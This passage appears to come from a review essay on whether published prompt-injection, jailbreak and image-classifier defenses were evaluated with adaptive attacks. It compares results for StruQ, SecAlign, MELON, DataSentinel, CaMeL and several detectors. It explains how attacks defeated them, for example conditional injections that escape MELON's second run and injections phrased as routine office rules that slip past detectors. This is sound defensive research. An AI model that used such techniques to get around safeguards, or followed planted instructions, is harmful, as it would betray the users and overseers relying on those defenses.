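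A "yes" to the second question was therefore a poor predictor of later test results. RPO came closest to following the advice on adaptive attacks, since its designers ran two with the real defense in place, yet it later failed almost completely. SmoothLLM has the lowest figure in the last row only because the later test used an attack that was not adapted to it. That figure comes from the designers of a competing defense, who had no reason to spend weeks trying to break SmoothLLM, so it is not evidence that SmoothLLM is the strongest of the three.

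Three papers are too few to show how common these faults are, and researchers are more likely to re-test well-known defenses. All three also appeared before Nasr's group published its recommendations in October 2025, so they can't show whether designers have changed their methods since.

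## Did papers on prompt-injection defenses follow the advice?

Software can often check whether a prompt injection worked. If the planted text tells an agent to pay a stranger, the evaluator can check the simulated bank account, so judge models matter less than they do for jailbreaks. The six questions about jailbreak defenses still apply, but the threat model is different. The user is honest, and the attacker controls only outside data, such as an email or a hotel review. The planted instruction may also look harmless, in which case training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a job applicant who hides "print 10" in a résumé that a language model scores from 1 to 10.

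### AgentDojo with fixed and new attacks

Designers often test agents on AgentDojo, the simulated environments that CAISI used. The usual attack supplied with AgentDojo presents the attacker's request as an important message and mentions the user and the model by name. Evaluators can replace this text with their own, as CAISI did, so AgentDojo is a static test only if they keep the supplied attacks.

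Some researchers have automated the replacement. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a ranked list of earlier injections. The model suggests why they failed and writes a new one, which the program tests on the defended agent. This cycle runs six times. The attacker sees only how often an injection works and doesn't know which defense is in place, though the 2019 checklist would allow the attacker to know more. Each injection also has to work for several different user requests, since a real attacker seldom knows what the user will ask.

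A fixed attack can fail even when there is no defense. Ma's group found that the usual AgentDojo attack succeeded 0.3% of the time against an unprotected Claude Haiku 4.5 agent. On an unprotected GPT-5 Mini agent, Nasr and colleagues measured success rates of 0% for that attack and 75% for their search attack. Any defense tested on either model with the fixed attack would therefore get an excellent result.

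### Prompting defenses

Spotlighting alters outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes three versions, which put markers around the text, add markers throughout it, or encode it. The paper reports large reductions in attack success. Another defense, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text.

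Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a defense that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The experiments suggested that the markers helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, so the team expected the defense to do poorly against attacks in some languages. SmoothLLM's character changes had a similar limit.

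Adaptive attacks on defenses of this kind existed by March 2024. *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024) tested five defenses, including one that puts quotation marks around outside data. An attack optimized to account for the defenses succeeded more often than it did with no defense. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) later reported the same problem for agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*.

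Nasr's group ran its search attack on 80 AgentDojo cases. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

| Defense | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
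| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

For the two prompting defenses, the paper contrasts fixed-attack success rates "as low as 1%" with search-attack success rates above 95%. The 1% comes from using Spotlighting with Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 28%, so even a test with fixed attacks would have shown that it had almost no effect there.

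Other static tests had also revealed weaknesses in defenses. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (2024) tried a combination of hand-written tricks on Llama 3 8B. The attack succeeded 86% of the time with no defense, 57% with Spotlighting and 21% with sandwiching. Designers could have learned a lot from static attacks by trying several on models known to be vulnerable.

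The GPT-5 Mini results don't fit the paper's statement that prompting defenses make models no more robust. Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, a larger drop than chance would usually produce in 80 cases. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget to overcome the remaining resistance, and their search results vary a lot from run to run. Spotlighting may still have some value on GPT-5 Mini, but no one has run the longer search that would test this.

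### Models trained to ignore planted instructions

StruQ separates the developer's instruction from outside data with reserved tokens. A filter deletes these tokens from the data, and the model is trained on examples to ignore any instructions there. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the prompt and its format. They tried to get around their own filter with nine kinds of slightly altered markers, such as ones with a typo or a different number of hash marks. These attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

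Chen's group followed much of the 2019 advice when evaluating StruQ. The group showed that its strongest attacks worked on undefended models, where they succeeded at least 97% of the time. It also reported where the defense failed. Against StruQ, GCG run for its usual 500 steps still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. TAP, in which a language model writes and refines the injections, succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. The group concluded that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

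The attack designed for StruQ did far worse than generic GCG, which the checklist treats as a sign of poor adaptation. The group could have followed up by combining the two, using near-miss markers and optimizing the rest of the text with GCG. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, using as markers the ordinary tokens whose embeddings were closest to those of the reserved tokens.

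They also tested SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer the answer to the real instruction over the answer to the planted one. *SecAlign* (2024) had claimed strong security even against optimized attacks. Each cell in the table gives two scores from 0 to 1, the first from a set of seven language tasks and the second from multiple-choice questions.

| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | GCG success | Success of GCG with near-miss markers | Score on ordinary tasks |
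|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.65 / 0.45 |
| StruQ | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.54 / 0.35 |
| SecAlign | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.48 / 0.34 |

The GCG figures come from only 50 and 25 cases, but they differ greatly from the original claims. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the variety of their injected tasks. The earlier papers mostly used one instruction, telling the model to print "Hacked!". A model can learn to resist that without learning to resist a planted request to summarize a text or answer a question.

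Adapting an attack doesn't always strengthen it. Jia's group also added near-miss markers to a hand-written attack, and its success on the undefended model fell from 0.52 to 0.31 on the seven language tasks. They suspect the markers made the text too long, since the adapted attack used about twice as many tokens. An evaluator who tried only this version would have underestimated the danger.

The two groups also reported different effects on ordinary use, but their results are compatible because they compared StruQ with different models. Chen's group used a baseline trained on the same data without the attacks. They reported that StruQ did not lower Llama's score on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model, and lowered Mistral's by 1.3 percentage points. Jia's group compared StruQ with the version of Llama that Meta had released, whose answers GPT-4 preferred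 almost four times out of five. Adding attacks to the training data may therefore do little harm, but a company that replaced Meta's model with the StruQ version would still get worse answers.

Jia and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by source, a method called Instruction Hierarchy. A hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two sets. These scores show that the model was vulnerable, but not how much the training helped.

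*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) adapts the SecAlign method for agents. During training, it inserts sampled attacks at random positions in the data and uses the model's own answers as examples of right and wrong responses. The paper reports that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The search attack by Nasr's group succeeded 96% of the time. The group's reinforcement learning attack broke StruQ in every case tried, often by imitating a message from the system.

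A successful search took a median of 37 queries against Meta SecAlign, compared with 14 against Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was built on. Meta SecAlign also completed more ordinary tasks, 73% compared with 57%. Neither improvement would stop an attacker who can make 40 attempts.

### Detectors

Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. When Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack each detector's decision and confidence score, it succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against the other three. Many successful injections read like routine office rules, such as a note that another step must come before the one the user wants. A detector can't reject such text without also rejecting many real documents.

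PIGuard did better, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that removes that much useful text will also remove some attacks. Nasr's group says it is unclear whether any of the detectors would still resist attacks if their false alarm rates were low enough for practical use.

Detector papers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above clean text. Jia's group shows that a detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks or flag most clean texts. Suppose clean texts score from 0 to 0.2 and attacks from 0.3 to 0.6. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1, but a detector that raises the alarm only above 0.5 misses most attacks. Attention Tracker, which monitors where a model's attention goes, had an AUC of 1.00 on the multiple-choice set but missed 69% of attacks. An early version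 of PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on the seven language tasks but flagged 89% of the clean texts.

Jia and colleagues found that the papers on PromptGuard and Attention Tracker had largely ignored adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defense. One such attack on Attention Tracker raised the share of injections the detector missed on the language tasks from zero to 66%, and to 96% when the attack could also rewrite the planted instruction. Carlini and Wagner had defeated ten image detectors in the same way eight years earlier.

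Ma and colleagues measured attack success rates against PIGuard of 28% on GPT-4o mini and 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, much lower than Nasr's group found. Ma's attacker had six rounds instead of up to 800 queries and never saw the detector's score. If a designer reported only the 4.6%, readers couldn't tell how much of it was due to a weak attacker rather than a strong defense.

### Defenses that rest on a secret

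#### DataSentinel

In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) check for injections by instructing a second language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead, so the defense flags an injection. The researchers trained this model against injections that a gradient method repeatedly adapted to evade it, and reported that it detected both existing and adaptive attacks.

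DataSentinel came closer to following the advice than most papers did. It created new attacks during training, which Nasr's group argues is why adversarial training worked for image models, whereas training on a fixed set of attacks fails. DataSentinel still failed against the group's reinforcement learning attack, which made the protected model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. The test covered two tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection, and the attack tried to make the model do one when it was asked to do the other.

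The original adaptive tests used hand-made attacks and GCG, which are weak substitutes for an attacker who can rewrite the whole injection in fluent language. The successful text redefined the model's task, for example by presenting sentiment as a clue to whether a message was spam, rather than ordering the model to abandon it. The attack's score also rewarded text that let the second model repeat the key, so the attacker optimized for both goals from the start.

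Running time mattered as well. Early in training, the attacker's simple attempts all failed and its score stayed low. It then found a few injections that partly worked and improved them quickly. An evaluator who stopped during the flat period would have concluded that the attack had converged and the defense had held. The 2019 rule about running an attack until its curve is flat can therefore mislead evaluators who use reinforcement learning, because the curve can be flat before the attacker has learned anything.

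#### MELON

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a hijacked agent's actions no longer depend on the user's request. It therefore runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a hidden, harmless request in its place, such as summarizing the text the agent has read. If both runs try to take a similar action, such as sending money to the same account, the instruction must have come from the outside text, so MELON stops the agent.

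The main tests of MELON used four fixed attacks. On GPT-4o, the usual AgentDojo attack succeeded 51% of the time with no defense and 1% with MELON. The other three succeeded less than 6% of the time on that model even without a defense, so they were weak tests of MELON. In the threat model, the attacker can plant text but can't see the agent's inputs or outputs. The threat model doesn't specify whether she knows how MELON works.

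Zhu and colleagues reported MELON's drawbacks carefully. It roughly doubled the number of model calls and reduced the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed from 80% to 68%. In all nine harmless runs that MELON wrongly stopped, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. The researchers argue that such requests are dangerous anyway. They also examined 66 attacks that got through and found that 73% aimed to influence what the agent told the user, which MELON can't catch because it checks only actions.

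Nasr's group tested MELON with and without knowledge of its design. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense, because some injections happened to trigger the malicious action only in the normal run. An attacker who knew the paper and the code soon raised the success rate to 95% with a conditional injection, which instructs the model to ignore the malicious part if it is only summarizing.

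The 2019 checklist allows a defender to keep a secret if she can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't extract it through queries. MELON's hidden request seems easy to replace. When Zhu's group tried four other requests, including translation and grammar checking, the fixed attack's success rate stayed between 0.9% and 1.5%. It is less clear that an attacker can't extract the request. She never sees the second run, but she can try conditions that mention different harmless tasks and note which ones work. There are few plausible tasks to guess, far fewer than the possible values of a cryptographic key.

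Changing the hidden request also wouldn't fix the main weakness, which is that an attacker could write an injection that takes effect only when the user's real request is present. She can sometimes guess that request from the kind of document she is altering. She needs to know only that a second run exists, and the defender has to assume she does under Kerckhoffs' principle. The 76% result shows that even hiding the whole design gave little protection.

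The paper's title calls MELON "provable", on the basis of a guarantee for a version with many hidden requests. With n of them, the chance of missing an attack is at most

exp( −2n(μ − θ)² )

Here μ is the average similarity between the two runs during an attack, and θ is the alarm threshold. With 100 hidden requests, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.03%. But the formula holds only if μ is above θ, that is, if attacks usually produce similar actions in both runs. A conditional injection is designed to prevent that. The proof therefore excludes the most important attacker, while the proofs preferred in the 2019 checklist cover every attack within a stated limit.

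MELON did better in the contest. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of participants' attempts succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, but on GPT-5 it made little difference. Participants didn't know MELON was in use, so these figures may overstate how well it works.

### Restricting what an agent can do

The defenses described so far depend on a model noticing or ignoring an injection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that limits the consequences of an injection instead. The agent plans its actions from the user's request before it reads outside data. The system also tracks where each piece of data came from, to keep untrusted text from reaching actions that matter. If a user asks for a summary of her emails, no email can add a payment to the plan, however the attacker words it.

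CaMeL's protection is the nearest equivalent of the provable image defenses. Both rely on an argument that covers all attacks rather than a search for them, and both need a system designed with that argument in mind. Unlike the image proofs of 2019, CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the size of the attacker's change, but it does require correct rules about which data may go where. Restricting the agent's actions also may not stop planted text from misleading the user through the agent's answer.

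Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios. Five of them, including Carlini and Tramèr, had also helped design CaMeL. Their reason is sound, but results from people with no stake in the defense would be more convincing. Ma's group tested CaMeL and found it the most effective of ten defenses, but it also caused the largest loss of ordinary usefulness on four of the five models.

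Part of this problem is hard to avoid. Ma and colleagues sorted user requests by how much they leave to outside data. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies everything, "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and recipient to the file, and "Do all the tasks on my to-do list" leaves even the choice of action to the list. Against GPT-4o mini with PIGuard, their attack succeeded in 17% of cases where the user specified everything and 54% where the user left the action open. In the open cases, the attacker can write the injection as ordinary data, so a filter has no suspicious command to find.

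Three other defenses that restrict actions kept the attack's success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. Progent limits which tools the agent may use, DRIFT checks actions against a plan, and ROPE requires that sensitive details, such as a payee, come from the user. On many open requests, Progent and DRIFT permit only actions that read data, which stops the attack but may also stop the agent from doing what the user wanted. DRIFT reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70% to 46%, while Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points.

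The remaining weak points tend to be the parts that still rely on a language model. DRIFT uses one to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and adaptive injections more than doubled the attack's success rate, for example from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o mini. Progent uses one to update its list of permitted actions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) targets that component with an attack that presents the malicious action as a necessary step so that the model will add it to the list. This follows the 2020 advice to find the part that matters and attack it directly. Progent's designers had also published their own adaptive analysis.

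### Defenses published since November 2025

Three later defenses allow a first comparison with the period before Nasr's group published its recommendations. ROPE, from August 2026, is one of them.

Another is a simple output filter, tested in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). The attacker tries to make a model reveal secrets, and ordinary program code checks each answer before the user sees it. The paper's attacker was a language model that learned from the defended system's responses over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but the filter let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Those failures serve as a sanity check because they show that the attacker was competent. The result applies to secrets that a program can recognize, but it provides little evidence about harmful actions, which no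 one can list in advance.

The third defense, RETA, trains a model to reason about whether an instruction fits the user's task. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests it with six adaptive black-box attacks and excludes the attack families used in testing from the first stage of training. It also plots the highest success rate any attack reached against each defense, which is stricter than an average. But the evaluation uses greedy decoding, so it doesn't measure what happens when an attacker sends the same text many times and the model's answers vary.

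The table compares the three with earlier defenses. A dash marks a point without a result to compare.

| Defense | What the attacker knows or sees | Attack that adapts to the defense | Length of the attack | Did the attack work elsewhere? | Cost to ordinary use | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, 2024 | Prompt and format | Near-miss markers | 500 steps for GCG | Yes, on undefended models | Up to 1.3 points | 100% |
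| DataSentinel, 2025 | Can adapt to the detector | Hand-made attacks and GCG | – | – | Training aims for few false alarms | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON, 2025 | Can plant text, sees no inputs or outputs | Main tests use four fixed attacks | No search | One of four worked well on GPT-4o | 12 points on GPT-4o | 71% to 95% |
| Output filter, April 2026 | The system's responses | Yes | Hundreds of rounds | Yes, on defenses that rely on the model | – | – |
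| RETA, June 2026 | Black-box access | Six automated attacks | – | – | – | – |
| ROPE, August 2026 | Success or failure only | AutoDojo and four other attacks | Six rounds for AutoDojo | Yes, 52% on undefended GPT-4o mini | Up to 7 points | – |

ROPE's entries come from *AutoDojo*, a study that four of ROPE's five designers worked on, so they were testing their own defense, with an attacker who didn't know it was there. In some cases, mainly against weak defenses, the AutoDojo attack did worse than the fixed attack. Ma's group attributes this to requiring each new injection to differ from the ones the search started with. Under the checklist's per-input rule, a case should count as broken if either attack succeeds, so the AutoDojo figures alone can understate the risk.

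All three recent defenses were tested against attacks that are revised after failed attempts, which MELON's main tests did not include. However, the attacks listed for these three are all automated, and Nasr's group had advised designers to also try breaking their own defenses by hand.

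## Do published checklists improve evaluations?

Adaptive attacks became normal in papers on image defenses around the time the checklist appeared, but the change had begun earlier, and many designers still ran them badly. Individual papers are better evidence than this trend of what designers do with written advice.

### A checklist filled in as a form

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, answered the 2019 checklist point by point in an appendix. Their defense is a kind of adversarial training that uses a second trained network, instead of PGD, to produce the perturbations. One version takes about half as long as training with PGD. They say they verified every item on the checklist and that their evaluation is therefore trustworthy. The table compares some of their answers with the rest of the paper, using the faster version's results on CIFAR-10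 at a budget of 0.031.

| What the item asks for | Their answer | What the paper contains |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities | The defense has no detector or denoiser and doesn't mask gradients | The main text gives white-box access and the budget |
| Adaptive attacks | PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the second network | Two standard attacks and the one used in training |
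| Proof that adaptive attacks do best | A reference to the results | PGD leaves 47.7% accuracy, the second network 49.7% |
| Proof that attacks converged | A plot in which PGD "eventually converges" | Accuracy falls from 51.2% after 20 steps to 47.7% after 100 |
| Released code and models | No answer | A promise to release the code once the paper is accepted |

The second network is the only attack built for this defense, and it does slightly worse than PGD. By the checklist's criteria, that is a sign of poor adaptation, but Jiang and colleagues cite the similar figures as evidence that their attack is strong. The form also omits the checklist's opening instruction not to follow the list mindlessly.

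Other checklist answers are good. Jiang and colleagues tried 100,000 random changes per image, ten times the suggested minimum, and confirmed that PGD always succeeds when the budget is large enough. The checklist may have prompted some of this work. A completed checklist also helps readers, who can compare each answer with the paper's results.

Jiang and colleagues trusted their most surprising result despite the form. In another experiment, they combined their method with adversarial interpolation training, which alters the training labels as well as the images. This version kept 79.2% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, 27 points more than the best version in the main experiment. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues later found in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) that the original test of adversarial interpolation training was too weak, and that standard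 attacks drastically reduced its measured robustness. The combined version may have the same weakness.

### Turning the advice into tests

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, write that designers "mostly neglected" the published guidelines because they are hard to apply. As evidence, they cite the thirteen defenses broken in 2020. "Neglected" is too strong for some of those defenses. Verma and Swami, for example, cited the checklist and drew the recommended plot but misread it. Several of the thirteen papers also came out in the same year as the checklist, so their designers had little time to use it.

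Pintor and colleagues wanted to automate the checking, so they defined six indicators that a program can compute from a gradient attack and the model being attacked.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Approximate the faulty step |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over random changes |
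| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that fails | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still improving at the end | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The example fools a simplified copy but not the full defense | Attack the full defense |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

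For incomplete optimization, the program records the lowest loss found so far at each step, in an attack that tries to lower the loss. It then calculates how much of the total improvement came in the last k of n steps:

D = | L(n) − L(n − k) | / ( L_max − L_min )

Suppose the lowest loss fell from 5 to 1 over 100 steps and was 1.2 after step 90. The last ten steps then account for 0.2 of the total improvement of 4, or 5%. This exceeds the 1% threshold, so the program reports that the attack stopped too early.

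Using the silent success indicator, Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last point of the search even if an earlier point had fooled the model. A designer who followed the checklist carefully could still overestimate a defense's robustness by using any of these libraries.

The indicators were tested on seven published defenses, including at least six whose original evaluations were known to be wrong. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator, while properly run attacks on an undefended network and an adversarially trained one triggered none. After the attacks on the seven defenses were repaired, accuracy under attack fell from between 32% and 95% to 9% or less. The 9% was for k-Winners-Take-All, where two indicators stayed on after the repairs. They correctly indicated that a better attack existed, since the 2020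 study had already reduced that defense's accuracy to below 1% with ten times as many random samples per step.

Even a good automated attack needed such checks. When AutoPGD, which adjusts its own step size, was run against a defense called defensive distillation, the defense had 99% accuracy with one loss function and 0% with another. The indicators flagged the run that produced the misleading 99%.

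Pintor and colleagues also attacked six newer models with AutoPGD and called all the evaluations unreliable, because the attack still failed on some images when the perturbation size was unlimited. One failure in ten images was enough for them to flag an evaluation. They didn't go on to break these models with a better attack, so the result shows that AutoPGD was imperfect but not how much it overestimated the models' robustness.

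#### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues took a more direct approach. They plant an adversarial example in a copy of the defended model and check whether the designers' attack can find it. Their binarization test works as follows for each image:

1. Keep every layer of the defended network except the last.
2. Create 999 randomly altered copies of the image well inside the perturbation budget, and one copy at the very edge of it.
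3. Train a new last layer that gives the original and the 999 inner copies one label and the edge copy another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the designers' attack on the new model. The edge copy is a permitted adversarial example, so a strong enough attack should find it or another one.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues also run a random search, because an attack's success is weak evidence of its strength if random guessing does just as well.

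Detectors need two versions of the test, one in which the planted example must escape the detector and one in which the detector must flag it. An attack that doesn't account for the detector may pass one version by luck, but it is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses. Others had already broken eleven of them, and the test flagged the original evaluations of nine of those eleven. It also flagged the evaluations of the other two, which Zimmermann and colleagues then broke. For one of these two, the original attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, and part of the network kept updating itself during the attack. After the researchers stopped the updates and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the defense's accuracy fell from 60% to 1% or less.

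The two misses show what the test can't detect. In the evaluation of EMPIR, one of the thirteen defenses from the 2020 study, the attack tried to move the model away from its predicted label instead of the true label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The modified models in the test never start out wrong, so this mistake had no effect there. The test for the other defense was too easy, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

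Evaluators can also adjust the test's difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack passes. A designer who wants to pass could make it too easy, so readers also need to see the result of the random search.

They compare a defense paper to a claimed mathematical proof. A critic can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without disproving the theorem. But someone who doubts a defense usually has to build a working attack, which takes much longer. With a test like theirs, a reviewer could reject the evidence for a defense without breaking the defense itself.

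### Sabre, five years later

None of this prevented a conspicuous failure in 2024. Sabre is a defense that cleans each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Its designers reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% at a budget of 8. IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) pointed out that some of Sabre's reported results were impossible. Sabre supposedly kept about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing. On a set of speech recordings, it was more accurate under PGD (96%) than with no attack (84%). Carlini listed seven recommendations from the checklist that Sabre's designers hadn't followed, including adaptive attacks, gradient-free attacks and random noise.

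The paper claimed robustness against adaptive attacks, a term from the checklist, but didn't run the test the term refers to. According to Carlini, the designers told him they meant AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and that Sabre wasn't intended to resist future attacks.

He broke the defense by changing one line of code. The designers had used BPDA to approximate the gradient of the cleaning step, but this step already had a good gradient, so the approximation only weakened the attack. When he removed the approximation, accuracy fell to 0%.

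The designers then changed their code three times:

- They added a rounding step with a faulty gradient that pointed away from adversarial examples. Carlini approximated the gradient instead, and the attack succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, although on a model he had trained himself.
- They added a different rounding step, which made the gradient exactly zero. He skipped the step during the attack and restored it for the final test, and accuracy fell to 0%.
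- They removed all rounding. PGD now raised accuracy to 100%, so he reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

The indicator for unavailable gradients would have revealed the zero gradient. The account of the correspondence comes only from Carlini, but other researchers can check the attacks because the designers released their code, as the checklist recommends.

He also gave GPT-4 the checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and asked it to name something suspicious in a particular passage or figure. GPT-4 correctly explained both impossible results, which shows that a reviewer with the checklist could have found the errors without running any code. It doesn't show that a language model could review such a paper alone, because he had hinted that something was wrong and told the model where to look. The same conference had accepted another defense with a flawed evaluation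 a year earlier.

Despite the promise of regular updates, the checklist's structure had probably changed little by 2024, since the section numbers Carlini cited that year still match the February 2019 text. When the same researchers had new advice for language models, they mostly put it in new papers.

### Why designers skip the advice

For language models, whether checklists improve evaluations depends largely on how much effort an evaluation takes. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that white-box attacks could usually break any undefended image classifier, whatever its size. Someone testing an image defense can therefore start with PGD and adjust it, while someone testing a jailbreak defense may first have to find an attack that works.

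A static test set saves a defense's designer the work of building an adaptive attack, which may take weeks. The prompts are ready to use, and other papers have published results on them, so the designer can quickly fill a table that looks like a fair comparison. Readers can't easily compare the result of an adaptive attack with results from other papers.

Designers also have to attack their own work. In the checklist, Carlini and colleagues quote Richard Feynman's warning that you are the easiest person to fool. They ask designers to change their mindset completely once a defense is finished and try as hard as they can to break it. But a designer who breaks the defense may no longer have a paper to publish.

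Schwinn and colleagues argue that academics are well placed to test AI systems rigorously, because companies have to balance robustness against usefulness and some start-ups sell defenses. This is true of academics who attack other people's systems, but those who publish their own defenses have much the same interest in favorable results as a start-up does.

Other researchers could correct these errors, but re-evaluations are rare, a problem already noted in the 2019 checklist paper. In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues wrote that re-evaluations had broken more than 50 image defenses, and predicted that nothing similar would happen with language models because testing them costs too much. Eight months later, Nasr's group broke twelve defenses in a single study. This counts against the prediction but supports the reasoning about cost, since the group included researchers from three large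 AI companies, which can afford such testing.

#### What reviewers and leaderboards could require

For image classifiers, some of the advice has been built into the tools. Pintor and colleagues report that AutoAttack warns the user if it encounters randomness or zero gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with AutoAttack, flags a result if a black-box attack does better than the gradient attacks. These checks come from the 2019 list and run whether or not the designer has read it, but they cover only defenses that the standard attacks can handle.

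Schwinn and colleagues want similar leaderboards for language models. They also ask reviewers to discourage attacks that lack public code or aren't part of an established benchmark. Taken literally, the benchmark condition would discourage the attacks that matter most, since an attack written for one defense is rarely part of a benchmark. Elsewhere in the paper they call such adaptive attacks crucial, so they presumably don't intend this. A reviewer could ask for a standard set of attacks for comparison, plus at least one attack built for the defense, along with that attack's code.

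They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger, then measuring whether an attack can make the model reveal the key. The evaluator knows that a solution exists, as in the binarization test, and needs no judge model to recognize success. Choosing the trigger is hard, though. If it is a random string and the model gives no hint that a guess is close, finding it is like guessing a password, and even an excellent attack would fail. The test would therefore need its own measure of difficulty, like the random search in the binarization test.

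### Objections to the adaptive standard

Some people object that most attackers aren't experts. Suppose that of every 100 people who try to misuse a chat service, 95 copy a published jailbreak and five write their own. A defense that stops only published jailbreaks would stop 95 of those 100 people, and a static test would measure that benefit correctly.

Carlini and colleagues reply that there is "no justification" for studying an attacker who doesn't know about the defense. This is too strict for a company that deals with such attackers every day, but the rule makes sense because once one of the five experts posts a working jailbreak, the other 95 can copy it, and the old test result no longer applies. Designers can still publish the static figure if they say it covers only known attacks. Sabre's designers stated this limit in correspondence, but their paper claimed more.

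Computing power is another point of dispute. Under the checklist, evaluators have to imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker, whatever the reason for the test. Schwinn and colleagues include computing effort in their definition of an attacker's capabilities, because real attackers have to pay for it. Either approach can be right, depending on the purpose of the test. A spending limit doesn't help measure the worst case, but it makes sense for a spam filter, because a spammer stops when an attack costs more than it earns.

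A limit still needs to reflect what attackers would pay. An attack that costs $1,000 to develop costs only ten cents per request if the resulting prompt works for 10,000 requests.

Most critics of weak evaluations would agree that a defense can be useful if it only makes attacks take more effort, as locks and safes do. The disagreement is over how to measure the added effort. An evaluator who uses an attack that doesn't suit the defense will overestimate this effort, just as she would overestimate accuracy. Sabre seemed to make attacks much harder, but the extra effort was only the time it took to find and change one line of code. Designers who claim that a defense makes attacks harder therefore need to test it with adaptive attacks as much as those who claim that it stops them.

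### Can software do the adapting?

Software that could design adaptive attacks would give defense designers less reason to skip these attacks and let other researchers test many more defenses, but Tramèr and colleagues ruled out such software in 2020. Pintor and colleagues partly agreed a year later. Their program can detect when an attack ignores part of a defense or gets stuck, but they found both problems hard to fix automatically because someone has to write a new loss or a better approximation of the defense.

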